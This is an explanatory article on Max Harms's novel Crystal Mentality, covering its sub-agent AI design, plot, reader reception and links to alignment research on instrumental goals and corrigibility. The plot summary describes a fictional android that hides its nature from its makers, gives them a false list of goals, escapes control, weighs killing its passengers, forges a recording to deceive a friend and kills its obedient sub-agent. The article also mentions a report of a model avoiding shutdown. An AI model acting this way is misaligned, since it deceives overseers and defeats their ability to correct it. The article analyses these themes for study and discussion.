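# Crystal Mentality: Max Harms's 2017 novel about an AI made of competing minds

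## The author, the first book and the design of the AI's mind

Max Harms, a writer and AI researcher in the western United States, released the science fiction novel *Crystal Mentality* in January 2017. It comes between *Crystal Society* and *Crystal Eternity* in the Crystal Trilogy. About seven separate minds, each with its own goal, share the body of the central character, an android called Crystal Socrates. One of these minds, Face, is the main narrator.

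Harms came to fiction from the rationality community, a loose movement that grew up around the website LessWrong in the 2000s. Its members care about clear reasoning and about preparing for minds smarter than human ones, and they had argued for years about machines of this kind. The author's note in *Sociedad, Trilogía Cristal Libro Uno* (2021), the Spanish edition of the first book, links his life and work to the movement. He had run a training programme in critical thinking, given talks on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human minds. He has worked there since 2017, the year of *Crystal Mentality*, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed him on its podcast. He works on alignment, the attempt to give an AI goals that agree with people's,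 and both his later research and a later novel, *Red Heart*, grew out of that job.

### Publication

Harms gave away the first book, *Crystal Society*. A LessWrong post, *ai fiction crystal society*, pointed readers to free copies in every format. Goodreads lists the book as first published on 22 January 2017, but that date must be wrong because the same page has a review from 28 January 2016. The Spanish edition gives the original's copyright year as 2016.

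Sources also disagree about when the second book came out. The Goodreads page for *Crystal Mentality* dates it to 17 January 2017, and readers were reviewing it by the middle of February. But the credits of Harms's *Mentalidad, Trilogía Cristal Libro Dos* (2021) give the original a copyright year of 2018. That may be the year of a revised text, but it can't be the year of first release. By October 2018 at least one reader had finished all three books.

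Harms seems to have charged for the sequel at first. In June 2019 a reviewer urged people who had enjoyed the free first volume to pay for the next, but by June 2021 another reviewer pointed to a page that offered the whole trilogy for free. The free Spanish edition of *Crystal Mentality* also dates from 2021. An editor working under the name Artifacs produced it, with Harms's permission, by correcting a Google translation. Harms has promised to release *Crystal Society* into the public domain on 1 January 2039, the year in which its story takes place.

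### The laboratory in Rome

In the story's 2039, automation has put hundreds of millions of people out of work, the rich buy longer lives, and famine spreads among the rest. Aliens, whom people call the nameless, orbit the Earth. They dislike communication and explain nothing, though they broadcast warnings that humans are perverts.

A team of scientists at a university in Rome has built an android with a rubber face and a half-metre-long crystal computer in its torso. The team wrote the software, but people don't know how to make such a crystal, and the first book doesn't explain where it came from.

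The AI's mind is made up of sub-agents, known together as the society. Each sub-agent is a part of the mind that acts for its own goal, and it has private thoughts, its own way of seeing and a wish to go on existing. The sub-agents call one another brother and sister, and they call the android's physical form Body. They developed from the several goals that Sadiq Naresh's team gave the software. Naresh, a mathematician and one of the project's leaders, had expected these goals to fuse into one mind because they were densely connected and had to act through one body. He reasoned from the human brain, whose two hemispheres can each think alone if a surgeon separates them but form a single self when a thick bundle of nerve fibres joins them.

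Face wants to know humans, and she wants every human to know and admire her. She calls this The Purpose, and feels it as burning when something thwarts it. She tells the story long afterwards to human listeners whose regard she openly wants, which is a reason to be a little wary of how she describes her siblings. Dream wants to be clever, so much so that he would avoid answering "four" if asked for two plus two. Wiki wants to know every fact, past or present. Vista wants to perceive everything that is happening now, from every point of view. Growth wants to become stronger in every way, including skill, reputation and physical resources, and Safety wants to survive. Heart, who arrives later, is concerned with the good of humans.

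The minds cooperate without affection. Face remarks that Wiki would kill a child to learn something trivial if he were strong enough and nobody would retaliate. He refrains because he is certain that some of his siblings would stop him.

### Survival as a means

An earlier generation of the society, not the human team, first made Safety, because every member had to stay alive to get what it wanted. Face works out for herself, in the first moments of her existence, that she must stay alive too. She has no inborn fear of death, but if she died, she could not know anybody and the living would forget her.

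Survival is an instrumental goal for her, one she wants because it helps with almost any other goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with nearly any aim would tend to protect itself, gather resources, improve itself and guard its aim against change. Harms explained the idea to 80,000 Hours using the example of money, which is useful to someone who wants to grow coffee beans, someone who wants fame and someone who wants to end factory farming. He also listed self-preservation, knowledge and keeping one's present values as instrumental goals.

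Several of the novel's characters correspond to items on that list. Safety is self-preservation, Wiki is knowledge, and Growth is resources. Harms took things that almost any agent would want as means and created minds that want them as ends. At least one reader had made the connection by March 2017, in a Spanish-language review of *Crystal Mentality* that praises the book's treatment of instrumental goals and names Omohundro.

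Some researchers doubt that machines will behave this way. According to Harms, the prominent AI scientist Yann LeCun holds that an AI will have no instinct for self-preservation because it did not evolve. Harms replies that LeCun confuses two reasons for self-preservation. People value being alive for its own sake, but a machine need only recognize that it can't finish its task if it no longer exists.

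The scientists in Rome make much the same mistake. Naresh announces that Monday's tests confirm that any survival goal has been removed, and concludes that the android will not try to protect itself. Safety is in fact still alive, but even without it the android would still have tried to protect itself, because Face, Dream, Wiki and the others had their own reasons to stay switched on.

### Strength

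The sub-agents share Body, and their goals constantly conflict. They settle disputes with an internal currency called strength. A sub-agent with enough strength can take control of Body and use it for its own goal, even if the others object. Doing so uses a lot of strength, which gradually passes to the siblings it overrode. In the long run, each sub-agent therefore gets a roughly equal share of control over Body, and gets it at the moments it cares about most.

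Strength also moves as gratitude. When one sub-agent does something that serves another's goal, strength flows to the helper, and neither of them can prevent it. In her first minutes Face can't tell a mouth from an eye. Vista teaches her to see, and Face feels her strength drain away as she learns. Vista does this to gain strength and to make Face competent enough to help keep them all alive, not out of fondness. The siblings can also give strength deliberately, in exchange for information or to repay a loan. When Face later asks Vista about hearing, Vista requests a small amount of strength in advance.

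To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Face and Wiki have 10 units of strength each. A visitor comes into the laboratory, and Face wants to spend ten minutes charming her, while Wiki wants Body to go on with an experiment. Face gives Wiki 3 units to stand aside, which leaves her with 7 and him with 13. During the chat the visitor mentions a new result in physics. This delights Wiki, and 2 units go back to Face as gratitude, so they finish at 9 and 11. If Face had instead used 6 units to override Wiki, and all 6 had passed to him, she would have dropped to 4 and he would have risen to 16. The same 2 units of gratitude would then have left them at 6 and 14, and Wiki would probably have won their next quarrel.

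The android uses an economic argument of this sort to reassure a roomful of scientists that it means no harm. It cites David Ricardo, the economist who showed that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Growth supplies most of the material, and Face wonders whether it also explains her own family. Vista is better at perceiving and Wiki at theorising, and each may gain more from exchange than from doing both jobs. The argument is a weak promise of safety because Ricardo only compared trading with not trading. He did not show that a party strong enough to take what it wants, or to remove the other party altogether, will prefer to trade.

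One of the society's original sub-agents was Sacrifice, the only mind the scientists had built to keep the robot obedient and helpful to humans. She fought every action that humans had not asked for, and often used up her strength as fast as she gained it. The market in strength suits minds that can save and bargain, and she would do neither. The others found her intolerable and killed her. When the scientists discovered this, they wiped the whole society and rebuilt it, Sacrifice included, and the new minds killed her again. By the time Face wakes, this has happened three times.

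The siblings can kill one another or, less drastically, put one another to sleep. A sleeping sibling loses contact with Body and with the shared memory through which they all communicate, and can only think privately and defend itself against attack. Dream, who has gained a lot of strength by talking the society out of danger, puts Wiki to sleep for an hour. Wiki has just beaten him in an argument about what to ask Naresh, and Dream takes revenge by asking the question while Wiki is asleep and will miss the answer. Later, Safety puts Dream to sleep after Dream blurts out a clever remark during an interrogation that could end with their destruction. Safety has enough strength to do this because he has borrowed a huge amount from Growth, which leaves Growth so weak that almost any of his siblings could kill him if nobody stepped in.

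Advocate, another presence at the edge of the shared memory, might step in. She is immensely powerful and rather stupid. She never weakens, gives no strength to the others and almost never communicates, but she presses them to wake anyone who is asleep against their will, and she fights to protect the living. Wiki suspects that the scientists added her to keep Sacrifice from being killed again. She did fight for Sacrifice, but lost interest once Sacrifice was dead.

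### One person in public

The society hides all of this because openness nearly destroyed it. Just before Face is created, the scientists replace Vista. The next day the android, which still calls itself "we", asks Naresh whether he is going to kill one of its minds. Naresh takes the question as a sign that the software has failed to form a single self. Mira Gallo, who supervises the project's ethics, thinks the machine wants to live, and she proposes to disconnect it.

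The siblings have seconds to decide. A few object that calling themselves "I" would be a lie, and would make it harder for humans to understand and help them. The objection is fair, but the majority overrules it. From then on Body speaks as one mind with many purposes, and the siblings don't discuss their society's divisions with humans. They also create Face, because none of them understands people well enough to keep up the pretence.

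The android keeps up the act when Gallo later asks it to list its goals. It names six, the correct number at that point, but replaces Face and Safety with two false goals: obeying humans, which it lost when Sacrifice died, and unifying all the others.

The android's most sympathetic listener is Zephyr, a young US Army captain. The US government sends her to guard it after terrorists destroy a laboratory in Shanghai. Most of the scientists treat the android as a machine, but Zephyr casually calls it a person in her first conversation with it. The AI escapes its makers' control, and Zephyr deserts and leads members of Las Águilas Rojas (the Red Eagles) in stealing the robot. The android itself describes the group, an international left-wing movement, as terrorist.

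The android then travels with Zephyr and five other Águilas to Olympus Station, the space station where humans have been meeting the nameless. It saves the aliens' ship from a bomb and persuades the nameless to carry all seven away before the United States can seize them. They leave for Mars, where human colonists are building a society of their own, with the siblings still struggling for control of Body.

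## The flight to Mars: several minds sharing one robot

The second book opens with Nathan Daniels, who deserted the US Army as Zephyr did, tumbling through an airlock into the nameless ship. The first chapter follows him in the third person. Until the landing, Face narrates the even-numbered chapters, while the odd-numbered ones follow Daniels, Zephyr and Michel Watanabe, a Japanese-Brazilian veteran of Las Águilas Rojas. Readers therefore see the android as its passengers do, and often learn only afterwards which sibling was speaking. A Goodreads reviewer compared the first half of *Crystal Society* to *Inside Out*, the Pixar film set in a girl's mind. The sequel adds the viewpoints of people outside the android. They mostly call it "they", as a neutral pronoun for one person, and don't know that it contains several minds.

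The ship is miserable for the six humans. Its gravity is nearly three times the Earth's, the heat can kill, and they can't breathe the air. They camp in small sealed tents in a walled garden and wear spacesuits whenever they go out. The android, which never tires, does most of the work and handles all contact with the nameless. It expects the flight to take six to ten days. When Zephyr asks to thank the nameless for the lift, the android tells her they hate talking and probably wouldn't appreciate gratitude.

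### The confrontation in the tents

Daniels goes for a walk with his suit's cooling switched off. Half delirious, he meets an alien robot on top of a wall. The robot calls him a pervert, in English, and talks about murder. When he tells the android about this, its voice turns oddly mechanical. If the nameless can speak English, the passengers may soon find out what the android has been hiding from them.

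Safety takes over, though Daniels can't know that. The android tells the passengers that it is their friend and that everything it has done was for their own good. It says it could get to Mars more easily without them and could pass off a torn tent as an accident. Then it admits that the aliens, called the nameless, want to kill all the passengers and that it forced them to carry the group. It forbids anyone else to talk to the aliens. Daniels, lying in a tent with heatstroke, laughs because the scene is such a cliché.

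Face narrates from here. She had wanted to keep the humans ignorant until Mars, and now The Purpose burns. She has saved a lot of strength, so she seizes Body's voice and starts repairing the damage. Watanabe shouts over her, demanding to know whether the nameless are hostages. Zephyr screams until everyone stops. Safety prepares to fight Zephyr if he must, Growth moves to support him, and Face knows she couldn't hold off both. But Zephyr only says that fighting will get them nowhere.

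Face uses the opening to apologise for lying, filling Body's voice with sorrow while Heart adjusts Body's expression and posture to match. She says that even explaining her hold over the aliens would make everyone's death 23% more likely, but concedes that she can't prove it. The number seems to be invented, since her narration never mentions a calculation, but it makes her refusal to answer sound like the result of one. Zephyr hugs Body, and Heart makes Body hug her back.

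Meanwhile, the humans in the tents have switched off their radios, and Watanabe is trying to persuade the others to disable the android. Body's microphones pick up every word. Safety uses the last of his strength to take control from Face and Heart. Face expects him to make another threat, but he tells the humans, in the interest of trust, that he can still hear them through the air with their radios off. Face thinks this is surprisingly wise. It may stop the plot without threatening anyone, though it is unlikely to comfort people who have just heard about the torn tent.

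Face pushes for control of Body again, Safety resists, and Body freezes. Dream then seizes control from both. He makes Body laugh, prod the tent with a finger and ask whether anyone has seen *2001*. In that film, a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew after discovering that two astronauts may disconnect it. Dream summarises the plot as a string of words, from robot and spaceship through doubt and conspiracy to aliens, then digresses into a riddle about English grammar. Daniels laughs again. One of the Cuban twins, Sam and Tom, asks Body in Spanish to repeat that.

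Dream seems to intend no threat. He has noticed a clever resemblance and can't resist bringing it up. But his audience has just been plotting to switch off a machine on a spaceship, so hearing that machine mention that film could sound like a threat.

Heart adds her strength to Face's, and together they regain control of Body. Face has it shake its head as if dizzy. She says the situation reminded her of an old story about a faulty robot and insists that she is working normally. Zephyr looks frightened as Face walks Body away to build a better cooling system.

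The siblings' market in strength lets each of them control Body at the moments it cares about most, but it works well only when those moments differ. In a crisis they coincide. Within the same few minutes, Safety wants to use Body's mouth to stop a plot, Face wants to use it to save a friendship and Dream wants to use it to make a joke.

### Zephyr sees one person

Later, Zephyr sits alone with the android while it recharges the suits' batteries. It tells her to use her authority to keep the others in line and predicts which three will obey her. She loses her temper and says it has been like a different person since they boarded: friendly one second, bossy and threatening the next, then apologising and trying to be friends again.

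This describes the siblings taking turns very well. But Zephyr believes she is dealing with one person, so she concludes that it is putting on an act and asks it to stop and be real with her. The siblings have no single real self to show her. The android, which has been pinching the bridge of its nose like a human with a headache, lets its face go blank and asks whether she likes this better. She doesn't. Face later mentions that the siblings had experimented with an expressionless face and voice on Zephyr, and that these tended to backfire. The blank face was therefore another way of managing her.

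In the months after the theft, Zephyr became the android's friend and then its lover, and she pictured a life with it on Mars. When the other passengers ask about the affair, she calls it a mistake, but she can't make herself side with them.

Face calls Zephyr her greatest ally. Face also keeps notes on Zephyr and maintains a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the likelihood of one thing depends on others, to predict what she will do. Face sees no conflict between friendship and prediction, because her goal requires her to both understand people and please them. But Zephyr loves Crystal, a character that Face and her siblings perform, and has never heard of Face.

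### Whether to let the humans die

During a quiet part of the flight, Safety proposes to kill the passengers, though Face notices no malice in him. He argues that it is too late to win the humans' trust, because they already know about one lie and have plotted against the android. The society doesn't need the humans for the flight, and they might expose the trick that keeps the nameless obedient. He suggests that Body make a hole in the tents once the humans are asleep and let them suffocate.

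She grants that this might be safer in the short term, but asks him to think about their arrival. Mars has three human colonies. Governments run Eden and Maṅgala-Mukhya, and both colonies would surely try to disable the android on sight. That leaves Rodríguez Station, which belongs to Las Águilas. Phoenix, a leader of the movement on Earth, knows who went up to the space station and will learn who came back. If the android lands without its companions, the colonists will work out what happened to them.

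Growth supports her for his own reasons. The society has powerful enemies and needs a base where it can build power and defences. Safety suggests growing strong somewhere far from humans, but Growth asks what tools they would use, since they have few supplies. The Martian colonies are already designed to expand. Growth predicts that if the android reaches Rodríguez Station in good shape, the society will dominate the planet within 128 days of arrival. He doesn't explain this number any more than Face explained her 23%, but he has less reason to invent one because he is talking to his siblings.

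Safety tries once more, asking what happens if the nameless or an accident kills the passengers. Face answers that the society must work to keep them alive, because everything ultimately depends on reputation, and Safety agrees for the time being.

Nobody in this conversation says that killing six people would be wrong. Heart would have said so, but the others deliberately kept her out of it, as they do with most discussions of murder. Face cares about the passengers in the sense that she wants them to like her and to help others see her as a person. She doesn't expect this to persuade Safety, so she gives him reasons that depend on circumstances. Her case would have been much weaker if Phoenix hadn't known who was aboard, or if the android had carried enough machinery to build its own base. If Growth is right about the 128 days, the society will soon need human allies less.

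For most of the society, then, the humans are safe only while they are useful. The android makes them bedding, an air conditioner, a chamber pot and a small airlock for passing things into the tents. Heart would have wanted the passengers to have these things for their own sake, but Growth and Safety want them to have these things because live passengers are more useful than dead ones. The passengers could hardly discover this by watching the android, since it would make the same things for either reason.

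### Lying to the nameless and to Zephyr

The nameless that humans had met at Olympus Station, whom the android calls walkers, turn out to be servants. Each walker is a pair of animals, one riding the other. Together they have eight limbs, eight eyes and no head. The rulers are the stalks, black plants whose vines and broad leaves cover the garden floor. The stalks operate robots and speak by radio through computers attached to their bodies. Walkers feed by lowering themselves onto the stalks, and thoughts pass between them by direct contact, probably in chemical form.

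The stalks therefore never developed language of their own, and they find language disgusting. The language they use has no questions, so the android must instead say that it is curious about a subject. They also have no concept of lying. They call the ship God and believe that it is going to Mars because they prayed. None of the stalks in the garden knows how to fly it.

In the blurb of *Crystal Mentality*, Face hijacks the ship, but Safety credits Dream with the crucial lie, the android's claim to the stalks that it is a mage. The stalks already believe in magic. A stalk that claimed this might be mad or right, but it couldn't be lying, and the stalks assume that other minds work like theirs. The android compares this to the human habit of seeing human qualities in everything. Zephyr makes a similar mistake when she assumes that one body must hold one mind. Face does this too, and her siblings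 often criticise her for treating the nameless like people.

The lie will fail if the stalks learn what lying is, or decide that the android is probably mad. So the ban on talking to them protects everyone, though it looked to Watanabe like a grab for power. Zephyr nearly causes a disaster when nine walker children come into the garden to feed. She waves at the smallest, whom the humans name E.T., and it waves back. Face says she never wanted to kill Zephyr more than at that moment. The stalks don't count gestures as communication, but they threaten to fight when Zephyr exclaims and the children hear human words.

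After the children leave, Face sets out to win Zephyr back. She thinks Zephyr can't forgive a betrayal, so she decides to convince her there was none. Heart approves the plan, since she can look after Zephyr more easily if they are on good terms. When Zephyr brings up the threat about the tent, Face reminds her that the android can replay anything it has heard, word for word, and then plays a forgery. The forgery still mentions going to Mars alone, how much easier that would be, and an accident with a torn tent, but now the android says that such an accident couldn't hurt it, since it doesn't need to breathe, and that it brought the others along to keep them out of prison. The recording is easy to forge because the voice is Body's own. Face also suggests that Zephyr is so afraid of being abandoned that she is imagining things.

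Zephyr could check this with any of the other five passengers. Instead she asks what hold the android has over the aliens, and Face tells her the truth about the mage. Zephyr laughs, then apologises for having been angry. The true secret helps make the fake recording believable.

### Watanabe's attack

Watanabe is harder to win over. Under the garden he finds a factory where walker children haul, weld and repair computers. The children who had played in the garden now shuffle about in exhaustion. He calls it slavery. The android replies that humans have no right to judge, and Watanabe decides that it cares only about itself.

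He is partly right. None of the siblings cares about these children, and even Heart cares only about humans. But his explanation, that the android's programmers sent it to destroy Las Águilas from within, is wrong. He announces that he will free the children, and when the android blocks him, he threatens to take off his helmet and suffocate. It rushes to save him, and he kicks its leg from under it.

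The trick works because the android needs Watanabe alive, but he can't beat it in a fight. It strikes him down, puts a foot on his chest and remarks that a tyrant would kill him as an example. It then helps him up, says its programming puts protecting humans first, and promises to help him free the children once they reach Mars. The claim about its programming is false, because Sacrifice, the mind whose goal was to serve humans, is dead. By nightfall Watanabe half accepts that the android is on his side, but mostly he is afraid of it.

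### The landing

As Mars approaches, the siblings debate whether to destroy the alien ship and everyone on it to keep the nameless elsewhere from learning about the hijacking. Face, Dream, Vista and Heart lean towards destruction if it would protect their reputation. Heart can lean this way because she isn't kind in general. She would regret upsetting the human passengers, who don't want the children to die, but she will accept that for a larger gain.

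Growth argues for mercy, saying that the passengers will eventually talk and that the society will look far worse if it has killed a shipload of aliens to hide a lie. Safety thinks sabotage is too dangerous. Wiki hopes to trade with the nameless even during a war, and wants to tell them about the deception once the android is safe, since they would value the information. Dream finds that challenge irresistible and changes sides, and Vista follows him without explaining why. Face and Heart, now outnumbered, agree to leave the ship alone provided nobody tells the nameless about the lie.

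The shuttles need walkers to operate them, so the android asks the stalks for the three children who live in the factory. The stalks insist that it kill the children afterwards, because they consider death better than communication. The android promises to, though the sibling minds controlling it don't intend to. The party splits up among three small metal boats, which carry them out onto the ship's artificial sea and through shimmering portals into weightless cabins.

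Zephyr panics in the dark. Body tells her to imagine a treehouse on a summer night and begins to sing a song that Heart composed without Face's knowledge. Body has speakers instead of lungs, so Heart can split its voice into several and sing in harmony with herself. She keeps singing until the shuttle touches down. All six humans reach the surface alive.

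## How readers received the book, 2016 to 2026

Nearly everyone who reviewed *Crystal Mentality* had already read *Crystal Society*, so its reception begins with reviews of that first book. On 28 January 2016, a Goodreads reviewer gave the first half of *Crystal Society* five stars out of five and the second half three, and compared the book to *Inside Out*. The reviewer was probably Kaj Sotala, who wrote regularly on LessWrong about AI and the mind. A year later, Zachary Jacobi agreed with "the review by Kaj" and gave the same split verdict. The comparison also appeared in a LessWrong recommendation that linked to a second review, by someone named Brienne. One person replied that the review was a bit scary and the economics on the book's home page were a turn-off, but that they probably needed to read the book anyway.

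The January reviewer liked the siblings, who have no conscience but still cooperate because it benefits them. Strength seemed to work the way some theories describe mental fatigue, in which tiredness limits how often a person can force through one aim over others. The main complaint about the first half was that the scientists should have caught the android contacting the outside world, because its method was so visible. In the second half, the siblings' politics give way to the android's plans, and the reviewer thought the plot became much like other science fiction.

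Many later readers agreed. One finished the first half in a day and spent nearly a month on the rest. Jacobi recommended the first half as a tract on how hard an AI might be to contain, and called the second half optional. In 2018 a reader who loved the first third doubted they would continue the series.

### The ratings

By March 2026, 300 people on Goodreads had rated *Crystal Mentality*, and 83% of them had given it four or five stars. *Crystal Society* had 815 ratings, 78% of them four or five stars. The sequel's slightly higher share may be due to readers who disliked *Crystal Society*, a novel of more than 500 pages, seldom going on to read the sequel.

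On Goodreads, 47 people gave the first book one or two stars. If none of them read the sequel, and everyone else was equally likely to read it and liked it exactly as much as the first, about 83% of the sequel's readers would have given it four or five stars (639 of the remaining 768 people gave the first book that rating). The whole gap between the two books' ratings could therefore come from unhappy readers dropping out.

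Most readers who compared the two books preferred the first. At least six reviewers of the sequel did, usually by a small margin. But a reader in July 2017 called the sequel vastly better, and another in January 2021 found it much more consistent.

### What readers made of the sequel

In July 2017, one reader cited the sequel's explanation of where the crystal came from, a mystery that had bothered them in the first volume, and its first-person account of an AI going through an ontological crisis and an intelligence explosion.

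An ontological crisis happens when an agent's picture of the world changes so much that its goal no longer fits. A machine built to please humans, for example, might come to see the world as nothing but particles and then have to work out which particles counted as a human. An intelligence explosion is a run of self-improvements in which each makes the next easier. People had discussed both for years as abstract problems, and this reader singled out the experience of watching them happen from inside. The Spanish-language review that named Omohundro had already praised the book for showing how a change in a mind's picture of the world affects how it interprets its goals.

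In February 2017, another early reader liked that the book treats human folly as an obstacle for Face to work around, rather than glorifying it as most novels do. The next day, a different reader called Harms the best science fiction writer with a sharp awareness of current philosophy about AI, but added that he had little competition. The same reader found Zephyr dull in this volume and thought the other human characters appeared too briefly.

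Some readers lost interest in Face as she changed. Hadas Sloin, a neuroscientist who gave the first book five stars, wrote in November 2018 that the android had become much less human in the sequel. She thought this was a logical way for an AI to develop, but it made the main character less compelling. For Sloin, Zephyr partly made up for this, though Zephyr's crises of faith in the android grew repetitive. Sloin still recommended the book and liked its darker chapters, some of which read to her like horror.

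A reader in June 2019 was unhappy with how the sequel presents its schemes. The first book had let readers in on the scheming, as a heist film does, while the sequel often revealed a scheme only after it had happened. The reader attributed this to the story's leaps in technology and didn't entirely blame Harms.

That explanation seems right, and it connects this complaint to the praise from 2017. A writer can show every step of a plan that readers could have thought of themselves. Once the planner is far cleverer than they are, the writer has to omit or oversimplify steps. Harms wanted readers to feel a mind outgrow them, and one result was that they could no longer scheme along with it. He still seems to have kept the plans sound. A reader who found the dialogue unnatural said in June 2017 that a story about a superintelligence fails once readers notice holes that its author missed, and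 had found none in this book.

Readers also disagreed about the nameless, the book's aliens. One, in 2019, appreciated the attempt at something profoundly different from anything people know but found the result one-dimensional. Another, in November 2025, thought the aliens were pretty well done and that the siblings' dealings with one another were the best part of the book. This reader objected that Harms keeps explaining ideas he has already established, which felt less respectful of the reader than the first book had. The reader would also have liked chapters narrated by Face's siblings.

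One reader couldn't stand Zephyr and gave the sequel three stars in December 2018, but reread it in January 2021 and gave it four.

### Alignment readers

People who work on alignment have written very little about *Crystal Mentality* on its own. When they recommend Harms's fiction, they nearly always mean the first book or the whole trilogy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to start the field, counted the series among the very few stories about AI that are "not bloody stupid", a remark the interviewer from 80,000 Hours read to Harms. This is strong praise, but Yudkowsky is Harms's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

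Someone on a LessWrong thread collecting stories about alignment suggested *Crystal Society* by title alone, alongside *Friendship Is Optimal*. The sequels' readership depended on people finishing the first book.

*Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021), a list kept by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, shows what this audience looks for. The group rates stories roughly by realism, readability and whether they evoke a specific useful intuition. Reviews of *Crystal Mentality* suggest it would do best on the last of these, since readers came away with a feel for instrumental goals and ontological crises even when they disliked the prose.

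In the essay *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fiction* (2025), Harms wrote that several people in AI safety had credited *Crystal Society* with alerting them to the risks of AI. A commenter on the essay said the Crystal trilogy was a major reason for their own concern. They said it had led them to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work and helped them grasp a few concepts, especially the difference between a mind that is merely faster than another and one that thinks in a better way.

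These reports come from people who chose to write to the author, so they can't show how common the effect is. Harms also writes in the essay that he grew up reading *Dune* and now thinks about superintelligence all day, but he grants that some inborn disposition might explain both.

The audience has stayed small. In *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It*, Lunt counted 81 Goodreads reviews of *Crystal Society*, one of his favourite series, and took its obscurity as evidence that good work doesn't always find readers. Harms recalled on LessWrong that he had released the Crystal books "with pretty minimal effort", and he made no paperbacks until shortly before Lunt's essay appeared.

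### *Red Heart* and corrigibility

Harms tried harder with *Red Heart*, the novel he released on the day he posted the essay. He approached many literary agents, found that even the quickest route would not get the book into bookshops until 2027, and published it himself. In the novel, an American spy infiltrates a secret Chinese government project that is building an AI called Yunna. The story begins in an alternative October 2023 in which AI has advanced faster than it really did.

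Yunna is almost the opposite of Face. Her builders want her to be corrigible, which means that the people in charge can understand, correct and stop her. When the spy says something embarrassing and asks her to keep it from the man she answers to, she replies that she will tell him both the remark and the request. Face, in the same position, would have promised to keep the secret and then worked out how useful it was.

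Corrigibility is also Harms's main research subject. Earlier work at his institute tried to give an agent both a useful goal and a willingness to be shut down. These conflict, because an agent that wants to cure a disease can't do so after someone switches it off. Harms proposes dropping the useful goal and training the AI to care only about corrigibility.

Harms hopes that people could then survive building an AI that is nearly but not fully corrigible. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described an AI that cares 99% about being corrigible and 1% about making paperclips. Escaping would let it make paperclips but would seriously violate its commitment to corrigibility, so it might instead help people find and remove its desire for paperclips. When the interviewer asked how anyone could know which goal would prevail, Harms said that you don't. He called the whole project extremely dangerous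 and would rather the world slowed down.

Lunt enjoyed Yunna as a character but doubted that anybody could build her soon, since giving an AI her particular value looks as hard as giving it any other. A commenter on *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It* thought corrigibility made no sense as an only goal, because an AI that always obeys would fail, and so would one that shuts itself down or freezes. Summarising the interview he recorded in October 2025, Wiblin pointed out that a perfectly corrigible AI would help an evil owner commit atrocities, and that essentially nobody had yet tested the idea by training a model.

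Readers of the trilogy may connect Harms's later work on corrigibility with Sacrifice, the obedient sub-agent whose siblings keep killing her. She resembles the older approach to corrigibility, in which obedience has to compete with other goals. The trilogy was finished by 2018, and Harms says he returned to corrigibility in 2022 or 2023 for reasons he calls incidental. He has not said that Sacrifice influenced his return.

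### Is the society a working model of AI?

In a January 2025 review, a reader called *Crystal Mentality* a "functional model" of what a general AI could be, with its internal divisions and wars, and said attentive readers would learn a lot about the changes under way in AI laboratories. The reader added that intelligence nearly as advanced as the android's already existed, 14 years earlier than in the story.

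The claim holds up best for instrumental goals. Harms told 80,000 Hours that this prediction has proved straightforwardly true, and his interviewer thought that experiments had begun to support it. Harms has also shared a report on LessWrong about an OpenAI model, under the title *o1 tried to avoid being shut down*. In the novel, Naresh believes he can make the android indifferent to survival by removing one goal, and that belief still looks unwise. It is less clear what such behaviour means in a real model. In his essay, Harms listed whether some models are power-hungry or only playing a role among the questions that are unclear in reality but that a novelist can simply decide.

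The conflict between the AI's minds matches today's models less well. Harms's interviewer suggested that these models seem muddled, with many conflicting drives, as people are. Harms largely agreed but thought they were becoming more coherent. He said the first version of ChatGPT was erratic, whereas recent models can work for hours on a single hard problem in mathematics. The sibling minds in the novel do not: on the flight to Mars they still seize Body from one another in the middle of a conversation.

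Competition between separate AIs is a closer parallel. When Harms began *Crystal Society* in 2014, many people expected a single AI to get ahead and take over. He wondered what would happen if there were several, and put them in one robot. He still thinks a single winner is possible, but he told 80,000 Hours that laboratories are now closely matched, with many different models.

The novel's AI differs most from current AI in how much anyone can know about its goals. Face can name all her siblings and what each wants, and strength is tracked like balances in accounts. Naresh's team wrote goals into the software, whereas developers today mostly train a model by rewarding or discouraging what it does until it behaves roughly as they intend. Harms says this leaves "very little ability to understand what is driving the machine". Researchers are making some progress at interpreting the inside of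 a trained model, but they usually can't explain why it gave a particular answer, and they wouldn't know where to look in it for a goal like Safety or Growth.

The people in the novel are in much the same position. They see one polite android, and it gives them a false list when they ask for its goals. Zephyr's confusion on the way to Mars is therefore a better guide to present-day AI than Face's confident account of her family.

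The sequel keeps the first book's design, and two readers of that book described its limits in June 2021. One gave up on the book, complaining that Harms avoids the problem of explaining a thinking machine by filling it with smaller thinking machines. That complaint is fair if the society of minds is meant to show how intelligence works. The other thought the siblings helped explain why personalities differ, because a person with a strong Face would care more about social life. This reader called the society a useful metaphor but declined to call it a predictive model, and the evidence supports roughly that judgment.

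Harms doesn't offer the trilogy as a picture of current AI systems. He recalls in the essay that an ordinary conversation with a computer was still science fiction when he started writing about AI, and that by 2025 he could find almost no stories based on the technology that now exists. He also worries about readers who mistake a novel's inventions for facts, because he has done it himself. He once told an important stranger at a party that the Disney corporation didn't own Disney World, a detail he had picked up from a science fiction novel.
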